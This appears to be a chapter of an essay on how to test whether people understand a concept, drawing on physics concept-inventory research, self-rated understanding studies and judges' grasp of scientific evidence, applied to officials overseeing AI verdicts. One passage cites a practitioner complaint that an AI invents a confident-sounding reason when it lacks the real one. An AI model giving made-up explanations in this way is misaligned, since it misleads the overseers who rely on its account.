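Halloun and Hestenes gave their original test to the classes of four Arizona State professors before and after a course on mechanics. One professor built careful logical arguments, one had won two teaching awards and put great effort into demonstrations, one solved problem after problem at the board, and one was new to the course and followed the textbook. *Multiple Choice Concept Tests* gives their students' average gains as 13, 13, 13 and 11 percentage points. Good explanations from well-regarded teachers left most misconceptions in place. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes an AI will give an overseer understanding just by explaining its verdict clearly.

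Eric Mazur read about these results in 1990, after six years of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. His students did well on problems he considered hard and gave him good evaluations, so he assumed the findings didn't apply to them. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer* (2007), he recalls giving them the test anyway. One student asked whether to answer the way Mazur had taught them or the way they actually thought about such things. His students' results shocked him.

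He then put two questions about electric circuits on the same exam. The conventional one gave numbers, and students had to set up and solve two equations to find a current and a voltage. The conceptual one showed three identical light bulbs connected in a row to a battery, with a switch that lets the current bypass one of them. Students had to say what would increase, decrease or stay the same when the switch closed. The bypassed bulb goes out and the other two get brighter. The current now passes through two bulbs instead of three, so it rises by about half if each bulb's resistance stays fixed.

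Students averaged 6.9 out of 10 on the first question and 4.9 on the second, which physicists would call easier. More than 40 per cent thought that the current from the battery would stay the same and split in two at the junction. Mazur compared each student's two scores and found that 39 per cent did substantially worse on the conceptual question, while only 9 per cent did substantially worse on the conventional one. Some scored zero on the bulbs and full marks on the equations. These students had learned a procedure for solving the equations but did not know what happens in a circuit.

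#### Comparing courses

Mazur responded by replacing much of his lecturing with short conceptual questions. Students answered alone, then tried to convince a neighbour, then answered again. In 1991, the first year of this method, the class average on the inventory rose from 71 to 85 per cent. The year before, when he taught the course conventionally, the average ended at 78 per cent, and he estimates that it started at 70.

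Classes rarely start from the same level, which makes such gains hard to compare. A class that begins at 80 per cent cannot gain 30 points, however good the teaching. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, therefore used the *normalised gain*, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves. If its average is *pre* per cent before the course and *post* per cent after it, then

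*g* = (*post* − *pre*) / (100 − *pre*).

Two of Wells's high school classes each gained 36 points but had different normalised gains. His regular class went from 28 to 64 per cent. It could have gained 72 points, so its normalised gain is 36/72, or 0.50. His honours class went from 42 to 78 per cent. It could have gained only 58 points, so its normalised gain is 36/58, or about 0.62.

Hake collected results on the inventory or its predecessor from 6,542 students in 62 courses. He called 14 of the courses traditional, meaning students mostly listened to lectures, followed set steps in the laboratory and took exams of standard problems. In the other 48, students spent substantial time on activities that gave them immediate feedback through discussion with classmates or teachers.

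| | Courses | Students | Average normalised gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 14 | 2,084 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Interactive | 48 | 4,458 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

After the average traditional course, a class still got wrong about three-quarters of what it had got wrong at the start. Every traditional course had a normalised gain below 0.3, as did seven of the interactive ones, several of which had problems such as teachers new to the method. The results also support Hake's choice of measure, because the normalised gain was almost unrelated to a class's starting score (a correlation of 0.02), while the plain gain was smaller for classes that started higher (−0.49).

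Hake acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. He asked for data in talks and on mailing lists, and teachers whose new methods had failed were less likely to send it. Nobody assigned teachers to methods at random, so the interactive courses may also have had keener teachers. PhysPort, a website for physics teachers, reports a 2016 analysis of published results from 450 college classes with 31,000 students. The result for traditional courses was 0.22, almost the same as Hake's, but the result for interactive courses was lower than his, at 0.39. The difference is still large, but Hake's reliance on volunteers had probably exaggerated it.

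### Why a few questions can be enough

Forces act in endless situations, so it may seem odd that 29 questions could show whether someone understands force. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) offer a formal explanation in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They mainly want to know whether exams written for people are fair tests of AI systems, but to answer that they first have to explain why the exams work for people.

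Let *X* be the set of all cases relevant to a concept. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function *f* that gives each case in *X* a 1 if it counts as a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, *f\**, is correct. The interpretations that people hold form a much smaller set, *F*ₕ, which contains *f\** and the ways people misread the concept. A *keystone set* is a smallest possible set of cases such that anyone with an interpretation in *F*ₕ who gets every case right must hold *f\**.

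For the official with the screening programme, the concept could be "evidence that screening makes people live longer". Suppose officials misread it in only three ways. The table shows how someone with each interpretation would judge two items. In the first, from the earlier example, a test detects dementia sooner and patients then live longer with the diagnosis. In the second, fewer people die in a group invited for screening than in a similar group that was not invited.

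| Interpretation | Dementia test | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: the figure must not depend on the date of diagnosis | 0 | 1 |
| Any improved figure is evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Survival figures mislead, but only for cancer | 1 | 1 |
| Screening figures always mislead | 0 | 0 |

Only the correct interpretation gives 0 for the first item and 1 for the second. Neither item is enough alone, because the last misreading also gives the right answer to the first item, and the other two give the right answer to the second. The two items together are therefore a keystone set.

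By the same reasoning, a test never needs more items than there are misreadings. Every misreading is wrong about at least one case, or it would be the correct interpretation, so a tester can include one such case for each. The test may need fewer items if one item rules out several misreadings. But 20 yes-or-no cases allow 2²⁰ interpretations, more than a million, and if people could hold any of them, the test would have to include all 20 cases, because someone who was wrong only about an omitted case would pass.

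Passing the keystone set shows that a person holds the correct interpretation, but failing it doesn't always show which misreading they hold. In the table, two of the misreadings produce identical answers. The tester could distinguish them with an item about cancer survival that people with one misreading would accept and people with the other would reject. A single item in the Force Concept Inventory is often enough to distinguish misconceptions, because people with different misconceptions choose different wrong answers.

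This works only if the list of misreadings is complete. Suppose an official believes that death figures are trustworthy and survival figures are not. She passes both items in the table. But when she is told that the share of patients who die within five years of diagnosis has fallen from 100 per cent to 0, she accepts it as proof, although it is the original survival figure restated in terms of deaths. The tester needs a third item to catch her mistake, and would think to write it only after meeting somebody who reasons this way.

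In physics, the list of common misconceptions is probably short, since everyone grows up throwing things and pushing furniture, and Swackhamer's interviews found almost no new ones. Sands and colleagues caution that other subjects may not have such characteristic misconceptions, only misunderstandings of what a teacher said. When an AI verdict concerns an obscure field, researchers may never have studied what people get wrong about it.

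The account also assumes that a person applies one interpretation consistently, but students often don't. Halloun and Hestenes found that 47 per cent of students said at least once that an object slows down when no net force acts on it, but only 1 per cent said so on every similar question. An inconsistent student can pass an item one day and fail a similar one the next, so real inventories need more questions than the mathematical minimum. The Force Concept Inventory divides the force concept into six parts and tests each with several kinds of question.

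Mancoridis and colleagues also suggest that a correct definition can serve as a keystone, since someone who can define a haiku accurately presumably understands what a haiku is. That seems reasonable for haiku, whose definition more or less tells you what to count, but it fails for force. The students Halloun and Hestenes interviewed could state Newton's laws and still gave answers that contradicted them.

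### Asking for the reason and the confidence

People can answer some items correctly even though they hold a misconception. Hestenes and colleagues admit that one of their questions, meant to test how forces combine, could be answered correctly by someone who thinks the strongest force alone determines the motion. One remedy is the *two-tier* item, which the science educator David Treagust described in 1988. People give an answer in the first part and choose a reason for it in the second, where the wrong options again come from known misconceptions.

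For the dementia test, the first part might ask whether the longer survival shows that patients live longer. An official who answers no then has to choose why:

- Patients spend longer with the diagnosis even if they die at the same age.
- Dementia has no cure, so no test could lengthen anyone's life.
- Figures about screening are always misleading.

All three reasons lead to the right answer here, but someone who chose the third would also reject a sound count of deaths. Two-tier items are also harder to pass by luck. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. If they must guess the correct reason from four as well, they get both right one time in eight.

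However, the list of reasons contains the correct one, which may remind an official of something she had not thought of. Showing her the reasons only after she has committed to an answer would help. The computers that gave the inventory at Harvard already worked roughly this way, because students could not return to earlier questions. Some complained that a later question had made them notice a mistake they could no longer fix.

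In 1999, Saleem Hasan and colleagues proposed the easier step of also asking people how sure they are of each answer. This helps to separate a misconception from a guess.

| | Sure | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Probably understands | May have guessed |
| Wrong answer | Probably holds a misconception | Probably doesn't know |

The most worrying overseer is wrong and sure, since she has no reason to ask for help before she signs, while one who is wrong and unsure may well look for advice. These labels are only probable, though, because people can be confident for poor reasons. Mazur asked students in class to rate themselves as "pretty sure", "not quite sure" or "just guessing". Their confidence went up after they talked to a neighbour, partly because some found that their neighbour had chosen the same answer. Agreement from a fluent AI might have a similar effect, so it would be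 best to collect an overseer's rating before she talks to the AI about the case.

### An inventory from 2026

Lamkin, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?*, show how researchers start an inventory in a field that has none, in this case chart design. They invited 114 university teachers to take part and received 38 course outlines from 35 of them, all in the United States or Canada. They extracted each course's stated learning aims from the outlines, grouped the aims into topics, and wrote 14 multiple-choice questions to illustrate them. While still revising the questions, they interviewed 10 of the teachers.

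One question is about a chart whose vertical axis does not start at zero. If the axis starts at 90 and two bars stand for 92 and 96, the second bar is three times as tall as the first, although its value is only about 4 per cent larger. In response to the teachers' comments, the researchers added a statement of the chart's purpose, because a design can be good for one purpose and bad for another. They also gave every option a plausible reason, so that choosing an answer also means choosing a reason, as in a two-tier item.

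The 2026 team began with what teachers wanted students to learn, whereas Halloun and Hestenes began with what students wrote. The team describes the result as a theory that later classroom studies will have to test. Starting this way is common and quicker, but it leaves open whether students actually hold the wrong ideas that the distractors describe. Sands and colleagues summarise a 2007 review by Rebecca Lindell and colleagues, which covered 12 inventories. Three had taken their distractors only from experts, three only from students and two from both, while the sources for the other four were not reported. The reviewers judged that only two of the 12 had distractors that could correctly identify students' misconceptions.

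## Can someone pass a concept inventory without understanding?

A person can correctly answer an item on a good concept inventory without understanding the idea it tests, and this happens often on a few items of the Force Concept Inventory. Researchers have looked for faults in that inventory for thirty years, so it provides the best evidence on how such tests fail. Most used the 1995 revision, which has 30 items.

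### Do the items measure one thing?

In *What does the force concept inventory actually measure?*, Huffman and Heller (1995) checked whether students' answers follow the inventory's division of force into six parts. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that students tend to get right or wrong together, on the assumption that such items draw on the same ability. Among 145 high school students they found two groups, one about kinds of forces and one about Newton's third law (two objects always push on each other equally hard). Among 750 university students they found only the first. They concluded that the inventory might be measuring scattered pieces of knowledge, or familiarity with the situations in the items, instead of one concept of force.

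Hestenes and Halloun (1995), in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, replied that the six parts describe how a physicist thinks, and that most of these students did not yet think like physicists. The total score can still show how far a student is from Newtonian thinking, even if the student's mistakes don't group into those six parts.

Halloun and Hestenes also guaranteed that a group of physics professors would produce a single, nearly perfect cluster. Their next paper, *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data*, shows why that prediction was unlikely to hold. In it, they imagine 500 people, nearly all of whom get two items right. If one person misses both items, the correlation between the items is 1, the highest possible. If two people each miss a different one, it is −0.002. If nobody misses either, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Professors with perfect scores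 would therefore produce no clusters.

Heller and Huffman (1995) again urged caution in their reply to Hestenes and Halloun's first paper, using the same title, *Interpreting the force concept inventory*. They argued that even a high score does not show that a student has a coherent idea of force. They had found only weak correlations in a group of 103 students who scored above 85 per cent. But students who get almost everything right differ too little in their answers for correlations to reveal much about how they think.

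Later researchers found more groups, partly because they used different rules for when to stop counting. Huffman and Heller had accepted a new group only if it explained at least another 5 to 10 per cent of the variation in students' answers. Stewart, Zabriskie and colleagues (2018) found nine groups using answers from 4,716 students in *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory*. Many of the nine came from the layout of the test, which has several items in a row about the same rocket or hockey puck. When the researchers removed the linked and repeated items, six groups remained, but these had little to do with the structure of Newton's theory. The researchers also built a model from the way experts solve each item, and it fitted the answers better than the makers' six parts did.

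A teacher can therefore use the total score but should not read the six parts as six separate abilities. A handful of items is not enough evidence to tell a student that she is strong on the first law and weak on the second.

Students' wrong answers on the Force Concept Inventory tend to follow patterns. In *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory*, Wells, Henderson and colleagues (2019) looked for wrong options that the same students tend to choose. They found nine groups of these options before a university course and 11 after it, and most groups matched a known misconception. One group included answers to questions about a head-on collision, a car pushing a truck, and one student pushing another. In all three cases, students said that the heavier or more active object pushes harder.

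When the researchers relaxed their standard for linking two answers, these small groups did not merge into larger, coherent ones. Students seem to hold separate wrong beliefs about particular kinds of problem, with no rival theory of motion connecting them. The distractors pick up real misconceptions, but finding one gives a tester little basis for predicting the others. A few groups instead came from linked items in which the second wrong answer would have been right if the first had been, so a student could lose two marks for one mistake.

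### Right answers for wrong reasons

A *false positive* is a pass without understanding, and a *false negative* is a failure despite understanding. Hestenes and Halloun estimated that someone who thinks like Newton has a less than 10 per cent chance of missing an item. They admitted that false positives are harder to prevent, since a random guess among five options is right 20 per cent of the time. Yang, Wells and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Modified Module Analysis to Include Correct Responses*, added right answers to the search for groups of answers. They found some groups that mixed right and wrong answers, in some cases because students had chosen the right option for a wrong reason.

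The item that students most often answer correctly for the wrong reason describes a car pushing a truck at constant speed. The correct answer is that the car and the truck push on each other equally hard, which by Newton's third law would also be true if they were speeding up. But many students reason that the forces must balance because the speed is constant. They confuse two forces on one object, which do cancel at constant speed, with the forces that two objects exert on each other. In one set of interviews, eight of ten correct answers rested on this mistake.

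*Validating the Force Concept Inventory with Sub-Questions* (Yasuda and Taniguchi, 2017) breaks test items into subquestions to measure how often students choose the right answer without understanding why it is right. One item shows a ball swinging in a circle on a string and asks which path it follows when the string breaks. The subquestions ask for the directions of the force on the ball, its acceleration and its velocity just after the break. The ball flies off in a straight line because no horizontal force acts on it any more. A student who thinks a force is carrying it forward will pick the same path, and only the subquestion about force reveals the error.

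Yasuda and Taniguchi counted a student as understanding an item only if they answered all its subquestions correctly. The false-positive rate is then the share of the remaining students who got the original item right anyway:

false-positive rate = (item right, at least one subquestion wrong) / (at least one subquestion wrong).

They first tested two items on 111 respondents, then four items on 524 students at Japanese universities. The table gives the rates in per cent and compares students who said they had studied the topic with others who had not, rather than following one class through a course.

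| Item | Respondents | Had not studied the topic | Had studied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on a string: path | 111 | 39 | 71 |
| Car pushing a truck | 111 | 26 | 50 |
| Ball on a string: path | 524 | 35 | 61 |
| Car pushing a truck | 524 | 13 | 52 |
| Ball leaving a curved channel: path | 524 | 58 | 65 |
| Ball inside the channel: forces | 524 | 11 | 8 |

The first survey was small, and its rates for students who had studied the topic could be off by 13 or 14 points. The second survey confirmed the pattern. On the string and truck items, students who had taken lessons but failed the subquestions were much more likely to choose the right answer than students who had never studied the topic. Their lessons had apparently taught them the right answers but not the reasons for them. The item about the forces in the channel shows that this is avoidable.

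Yasuda and Taniguchi call the first three of these items invalid because, they argue, people who don't understand a point should do equally badly whether or not they have had lessons on it. That standard may be too strict. Someone who has taken a course and misses one subquestion probably understands more than a beginner who misses them all, yet both count as not understanding. A sound answer also counts as a false positive if the person makes a careless slip on a subquestion. But the interviews had already turned up clearly wrong reasoning on these same three items, so strictness cannot explain the whole result.

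In a larger study, *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018) used valid answers from 1,110 students to estimate how much false positives inflate the total score. On average, a student who scored 15 out of 30 got nearly two of those points from false positives on the same four items. For students with perfect scores, the inflation was only about 2 per cent. This agrees with Hestenes and Halloun, who had said that a teacher can learn little from one right answer but a lot from a near-perfect total.

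The false-pass rates matter most when a tester has only one item. Suppose 100 officials answer an item about screening after a briefing, and 40 of them understand the point and always answer correctly. If half of the other 60 also pass, as on the truck item, 30 of the 70 passes are false. If only 8 per cent of them pass, as on the forces in the channel, about 5 of the 45 passes are false. Requiring officials to pass a second item as weak as the truck item would cut the false passes from 30 of 70 to 15 of 55, provided that the wrong reason that works on one item doesn't also work on the other.

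### The same student a week later

A person can also answer the same item differently the second time. For *The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory*, Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues (2011) gave the test twice within a week to 100 students at a college in Montreal. The students had no lessons on mechanics in between, so their understanding should have stayed the same. Their average score rose only from 46.9 to 48.5 per cent, and the correlation between their two totals was 0.89, above the usual standard of 0.80. Yet the students changed 31 per cent of their answers, or more than nine each on average.

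The totals held steady because the changes mostly cancelled out. About 8 per cent of all answers went from right to wrong and 10 per cent from wrong to right. Another 13 per cent went from one wrong option to another, which did not affect the score.

Passing or failing these students on one item would therefore have given the opposite result a week later for about 18 in every 100. Wrong answers were even less stable. A student who chose a wrong option had only a 57 per cent chance of choosing it again, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence of the matching misconception. Lasry and colleagues suggest that an item brings several ideas to mind, each with some probability, and that the student's answer depends on which one prevails that day.

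This is hard to reconcile with the 1985 interviews, in which students nearly always stood by their written answers. People may defend an answer more firmly when someone asks them about it. The Montreal students also earned bonus points for retaking the test, and some may have hurried through it. They averaged below 50 per cent, so many had probably learned only half of the subject and could easily change their answers. An official who has just learned about lead time is probably more like these students than like a physicist.

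The total score is safer for judging one person, but it also varies between sittings. The change in a student's total had a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points, or about two and a half items. Hestenes and Halloun treat 60 per cent as the point where students begin to use Newton's ideas coherently, and 85 per cent as mastery. A student who scores 18 out of 30, exactly 60 per cent, could easily have scored 16 the week before.

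### The same physics in a new setting

The physicists McCullough and Meltzer tested whether the settings of the items affect students' answers. According to Wells and colleagues, 222 students received at random either the original inventory or a version with the same physics in settings stereotypically more familiar to women. The two groups' results differed significantly on four items. In the original, one of these is about a bowling ball falling from an aeroplane, two are about a rocket and one is about a chair on a floor. With 30 items to compare, one or two such differences would be likely by chance, so some of the four may not be real. In a later experiment with students who were not taking physics, women did about as well on either version, while men did worse on the new one.

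The average score may depend less on an item's setting than this suggests. In 2007, John Stewart and two colleagues changed the settings of ten items, for example by replacing a truck and a car with a bowling ball and a marble. According to Yasuda and colleagues, these changes hardly affected the average score.

An unlucky choice of setting for a question can still decide one person's result. Several items, including those about the bowling ball and the rocket, are harder for women than for men who do equally well on the rest of the test. In the largest sample researchers have checked for this difference, removing the unfair items halved the gap between men's and women's scores.

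The setting of the bowling ball question can also produce a false negative, where a student understands the motion but answers incorrectly. The question asks what a person on the ground would see, but Hull, Yasuda and Mae (2024), in *A methodology for generating subquestions for the Force Concept Inventory*, point out that a student may imagine sitting in the aeroplane, from where the ball seems to drop straight down. An official could make the same kind of mistake with the dementia test by taking "living longer with the diagnosis" to mean "living longer".

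### Leaked answers and chatbots

Halloun and Hestenes concede that students score higher when a teacher tells them to memorise the correct options. They report that the improvement fades quickly because the wrong options are tempting, but they give no figures. Even if it does fade quickly, students who take the test the day after memorising the answers may not have forgotten them yet.

Teachers can produce a milder version of this effect without revealing anything about the test. A lesson about balls on strings prepares students for the item about a ball on a string, whether or not they understand why the ball moves in a straight line once the string breaks. Yasuda and Taniguchi suggest that some of their false positives came from students who remembered the answer to a similar problem.

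Students who take the test at home can also look things up. In an online course Hull taught, several students who were otherwise doing badly scored 30 out of 30. They had little reason to cheat, since they earned extra credit just for finishing. Hull and colleagues propose replacing leaked items with subquestions.

New items stop people from passing by memorising old ones, but people can now pass by asking a chatbot. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models on a new 21-item inventory about how motion looks from different viewpoints, such as a moving boat. Nobody had put the items or answers online, so the models could not have learned them in training. The researchers submitted each item 30 times to each model in December 2025 and January 2026.

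| | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89 |
| GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode on | 85–86 |
| GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off | 73 |
| 267 first-year physics students | 62 |

Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so a student today can probably get better help than these results suggest. Most of the errors came from misreading drawings. On an item about a drone that flies across a river, GPT-5.2 with reasoning off chose the same wrong option all 30 times, while 84 per cent of the students answered correctly. A written case about screening has no drawing, so it would not lead to that kind of error.

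The models also produced false positives. On one item, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the drawing in 23 of 30 attempts but chose the right answer every time. Someone who copies a chatbot's answer and explanation may therefore hand in a correct conclusion with a faulty reason, and learn the faulty reason too. Tufino and colleagues recommend giving concept inventories in person and under supervision.

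### One person or a class average

Random errors shrink when a tester averages over many people. If one student's total typically moves by 8.5 points in a week, the average of 100 students moves by only about 0.85 points, provided their changes are independent. So the instability that makes a single item useless for judging an official hardly affects a comparison of two courses. Settings also have little effect on an average if they help some people and hinder others, but they have more when they put a whole group at a disadvantage.

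False positives always raise the score, so they don't average out in a larger class. A researcher can still estimate how much they inflate the average and subtract that amount, as Yasuda and colleagues propose. This correction doesn't work for one official, because she either understood the truck item or she didn't, and taking off half a point would be wrong in either case. Leaked answers, chatbots and lessons aimed at particular items are worse, because they can make the average unreliable too. They may affect one class and not another, so a class that rehearsed the answers can score as well as one that understood the material.

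If the tester uses only the total score, the dispute over factors matters for neither purpose, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to tell an official which part of the argument she has missed. The inventory's makers want more evidence for such a diagnosis, and for any decision about one person. Halloun and Hestenes call the items "merely probes of student thinking" and advise teachers to supplement an individual's results with information from other sources.

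## Why not ask people whether they understand, or have them explain?

The official's opinion of whether she understands the AI's advice is poor evidence that she does. Having her explain the advice in her own words can provide good evidence, but only if she worked out the explanation herself, which is hard to tell when an AI has already explained everything to her. Both methods would be much easier than writing good test items, and even a good item can give a wrong result.

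### How well do people judge their own understanding?

Most people believe they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied this overconfidence in 2002 and called it the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In experiments of this kind, people first learn to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes how participants see a poor, a middling and a good explanation of a crossbow to learn what the numbers mean.

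*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the rest of Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, including zips and can openers, then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of them work. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Across several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

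Rozenblit and Keil found less overconfidence about facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that people don't simply turn modest after any difficult task. The difference may arise because anyone can check in a second whether they know a capital city, while checking whether they can explain a zip takes much longer.

A lower second rating also doesn't prove that the first was wrong. Rebecca Lawson's research on bicycles is better evidence, because her participants had to choose the drawing that showed where the chain goes. One wrong drawing had the chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer. NPR Illinois (2015) reports that more than a quarter of people chose a wrong drawing in one study and 43 per cent did in another. People who knew more about bicycles did better but still made mistakes.

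*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers a kinder interpretation. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how it uses radio waves. When people rate their understanding of a device, they may be rating how well they can use it. An official might likewise say that she understands the AI's advice because she knows what it tells her to do. A tester could ask more precisely whether she can explain how survival rises when nobody lives longer, but she would still be judging her own understanding.

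Looking things up makes people even more confident. In the nine experiments of *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that people who search the internet for explanations mistake access to information for their own understanding of it. Flanagin and Lew (2022) give the example of people who searched for answers about the phases of the Moon and were then more confident that they could answer unrelated questions about American history than people who had relied on memory.

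In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Similarly, an official who spent an afternoon questioning an AI might feel surer of herself than a colleague who read the same points in a memo. Fisher observes that losing internet access, as on a flight without Wi-Fi, can rudely remind us how much of our knowledge is not our own.

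These experiments were about search engines. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that asking an AI contributes to the same illusion, and that people are more at risk if they defer to the source or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. It does not test this with an experiment. But *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem particularly likely to overestimate their understanding when someone has explained something to them, which is exactly the official's situation.

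People mostly overrate their own understanding, so a low self-rating is more reliable than a high one. An official who says she doesn't follow the advice is probably right, and there is little point in testing her before someone has helped her.

### What judges said about scientific evidence, and what they knew

American judges have overseen the verdicts of human experts for decades. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to decide for themselves whether scientific evidence is reliable, and many states later adopted the rule. Moreno's *Eyes Wide Shut* lists the court's four criteria for judges to consider: whether scientists can test the claim and could prove it false, how often the method gives wrong results, whether other experts have reviewed the work, and whether the field generally accepts it.

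For *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) interviewed a representative sample of 400 state judges by telephone. According to Moreno, 94 per cent of them said that *Daubert* had some or a great deal of value for their decisions. The researchers also examined how the judges would apply each criterion. Only 5 per cent gave answers that showed a clear understanding of the scientific meaning of falsifiability, and only 4 per cent did so for error rate.

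So about 376 of the 400 judges valued the ruling, but only about 20 could show they understood that a claim is falsifiable if some possible result would prove it wrong. About 16 could show they understood what an error rate is. A judge who found the criteria useful presumably believed she knew what they meant, although valuing a rule is not quite the same as claiming to understand it.

The figures may understate how much judges understand. A judge on the telephone has no time to prepare, whereas in court the lawyers can explain what an error rate is and why it matters. The percentages also depend on how clear an answer the researchers required. Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002), in *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony*, point out that only somewhat more than half of the judges came from states that followed *Daubert*, so the others had less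 reason to learn its criteria. But that can't explain much, because even if all 20 judges who understood falsifiability came from those states, they would be fewer than 10 per cent of the judges there.

Judges appear better informed in a newer national survey. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, found that judges considered DNA the most reliable forensic evidence and bitemarks and shoeprints the least. On average they underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but much less than lawyers, the public and even some forensic practitioners did. This doesn't show that judges now understand error rates better than in 2001, because someone can know that bitemarks are unreliable without knowing how anyone would measure their error rate.

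Judges who reported more training also reported excluding more evidence. They may have become better at recognising bad science, or only more suspicious of evidence in general.

### The case for asking for an explanation

Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered how little they knew by trying to explain it. Someone who starts to write that a bicycle chain turns the wheels has to decide which wheel, and may then notice that she isn't sure. Noticing this helps her even if nobody reads her explanation.

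The result depends on what the tester asks her to explain. Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes a summary of experiments on political opinions by Philip Fernbach and three colleagues. When people had to explain in detail how a policy would work, they became less confident that they understood it, and their views became more moderate. Neither happened when they listed their reasons for favouring or opposing the policy. An official who lists her reasons for rejecting the screening programme may likewise not notice the gaps in her knowledge. If she has to describe, step by step, how an earlier diagnosis raises the survival figure, she has to consider when the counting starts.

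Explanations also have advantages for the tester. The official has no options to guess from, and she may reveal a misreading that nobody anticipated, which a keystone set built from known misreadings would not detect.

Software teams need such a check because an AI can write working code that nobody on the team understands. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources on this problem, most of them articles by practitioners. It advises developers to explain in their own words what AI-written code does, and why they chose that approach, before merging it into the shared program.

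Some practitioners want a "comprehension gate", a rule that nobody may merge AI-written code until they have shown that they understand it. One says that developers should be able to explain how the code normally works, how it can fail and why they preferred it to the alternatives. Another describes setting up the AI to quiz the developer and block the change until she can explain it. Another proposal is a regular audit of whether two engineers can explain each file that changes often.

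All this is advice and personal experience. Tavantzis and colleagues did not measure whether such gates improve anyone's understanding, and they call for studies to find out. But it seems sensible to suggest, as they do, that when a developer can't explain the code, the team should treat this as a gap to close before merging, not as a reason to reject the code, which may be good. Likewise, an official's failure to explain an AI's verdict doesn't make the verdict wrong.

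### When the AI has already supplied the words

Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to write about how zips work without having just heard an explanation. If they had just heard one, many could probably have written a decent account and still rated their understanding highly. Someone overseeing an AI verdict has always just been given an explanation. In the earlier example, both officials could state the AI's reason correctly, but only one understood it.

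Requiring an official to use her own words only rules out copying. She can replace "earlier diagnosis" with "finds the cancer sooner" without thinking about either phrase, and a chatbot can do it for her. The reason she rewords might also be wrong. One practitioner in the software review complains that an AI will invent a confident-sounding reason when it doesn't have the real one. Another says that generated explanations are a useful starting point but can't replace the team "deciding what it believes".

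A large French study shows that agreeing with a correct general statement can be weak evidence of understanding it. In *Emergence of Conformist Thinking Under Strong Paradigmatic Pressure*, Blanquet and Picholle (2019) examined whether people accept that motion is relative, meaning that its description depends on the observer. The 2,115 first-year science students each answered the three questions paraphrased in the table.

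| Question | Form | Answers consistent with relativity |
|---|---|---|
| Does the description of an object's motion depend on who observes it? | Multiple choice | 88% |
| A mother sees her child turning on a merry-go-round. From the child's point of view, is it the mother who turns around him? | Multiple choice | 74% |
| Someone who has watched the Sun and the shadow of a stick says that the Sun goes around the Earth in 24 hours. What do you answer? | Open | 3% |

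The first two questions differ mainly in that one is abstract and the other concrete. About 76 per cent of the students who accepted the general statement also accepted the merry-go-round example, but roughly 56 per cent of those who rejected the general statement accepted the example too. Students who agreed with the principle were therefore somewhat more likely to apply it, but a tester who relied on that agreement would have been wrong about nearly a quarter of them.

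The drop to 3 per cent is harder to interpret. The third question was open, so students had to think of the observer's viewpoint themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. Blanquet and Picholle gave 166 trainee primary school teachers a version that spelled out the view from Earth, and only 10 per cent sided with the pupil who defended it. Those trainees were among 792 other people, including working teachers, who answered only questions about the Sun and the Earth. About 4 per cent of the 792 gave answers consistent with relativity.

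Blanquet and Picholle mostly blame social pressure. Everyone learns that educated people say the Earth goes around the Sun, and a contestant on the French *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* was mocked worldwide for getting this wrong. In one school class, 21 pupils applied relativity to Venus and the Sun, apparently without trouble, but a week later only one of them applied it to the Earth and the Sun. Some of the students may also have had a point when they replied "No, it's the Earth that turns", because physicists can detect the Earth's rotation without looking at the sky, though this reply ignores the observer's point of view.

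So the 3 per cent is a bad estimate of how many students understood relativity. An official may feel similar pressure from the slogan "Early detection saves lives", which most people have heard since childhood.

### What makes an explanation good evidence?

The less of an explanation the official could have taken from the AI, the better evidence it is that she understands. A tester can start by asking for something the AI's text doesn't contain. For instance, the tester might ask her to answer a councillor who objects that patients used to live three years after diagnosis and now live ten, so the programme must be working. She would have to find the mistake in his reasoning, which she can't do just by paraphrasing the AI's advice.

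Follow-up questions are even more useful. Judicature's *Up to the Courts* quotes a judge who asked an expert witness for the error rate of his method. The witness said it was zero. The judge asked how that was possible, and the witness replied that the defendant had been convicted in every case where he had testified. The juries had presumably listened to his testimony, so their verdicts couldn't show whether it was right. His first answer was a number, as it should have been, and only the second question revealed that he didn't know what an error rate was.

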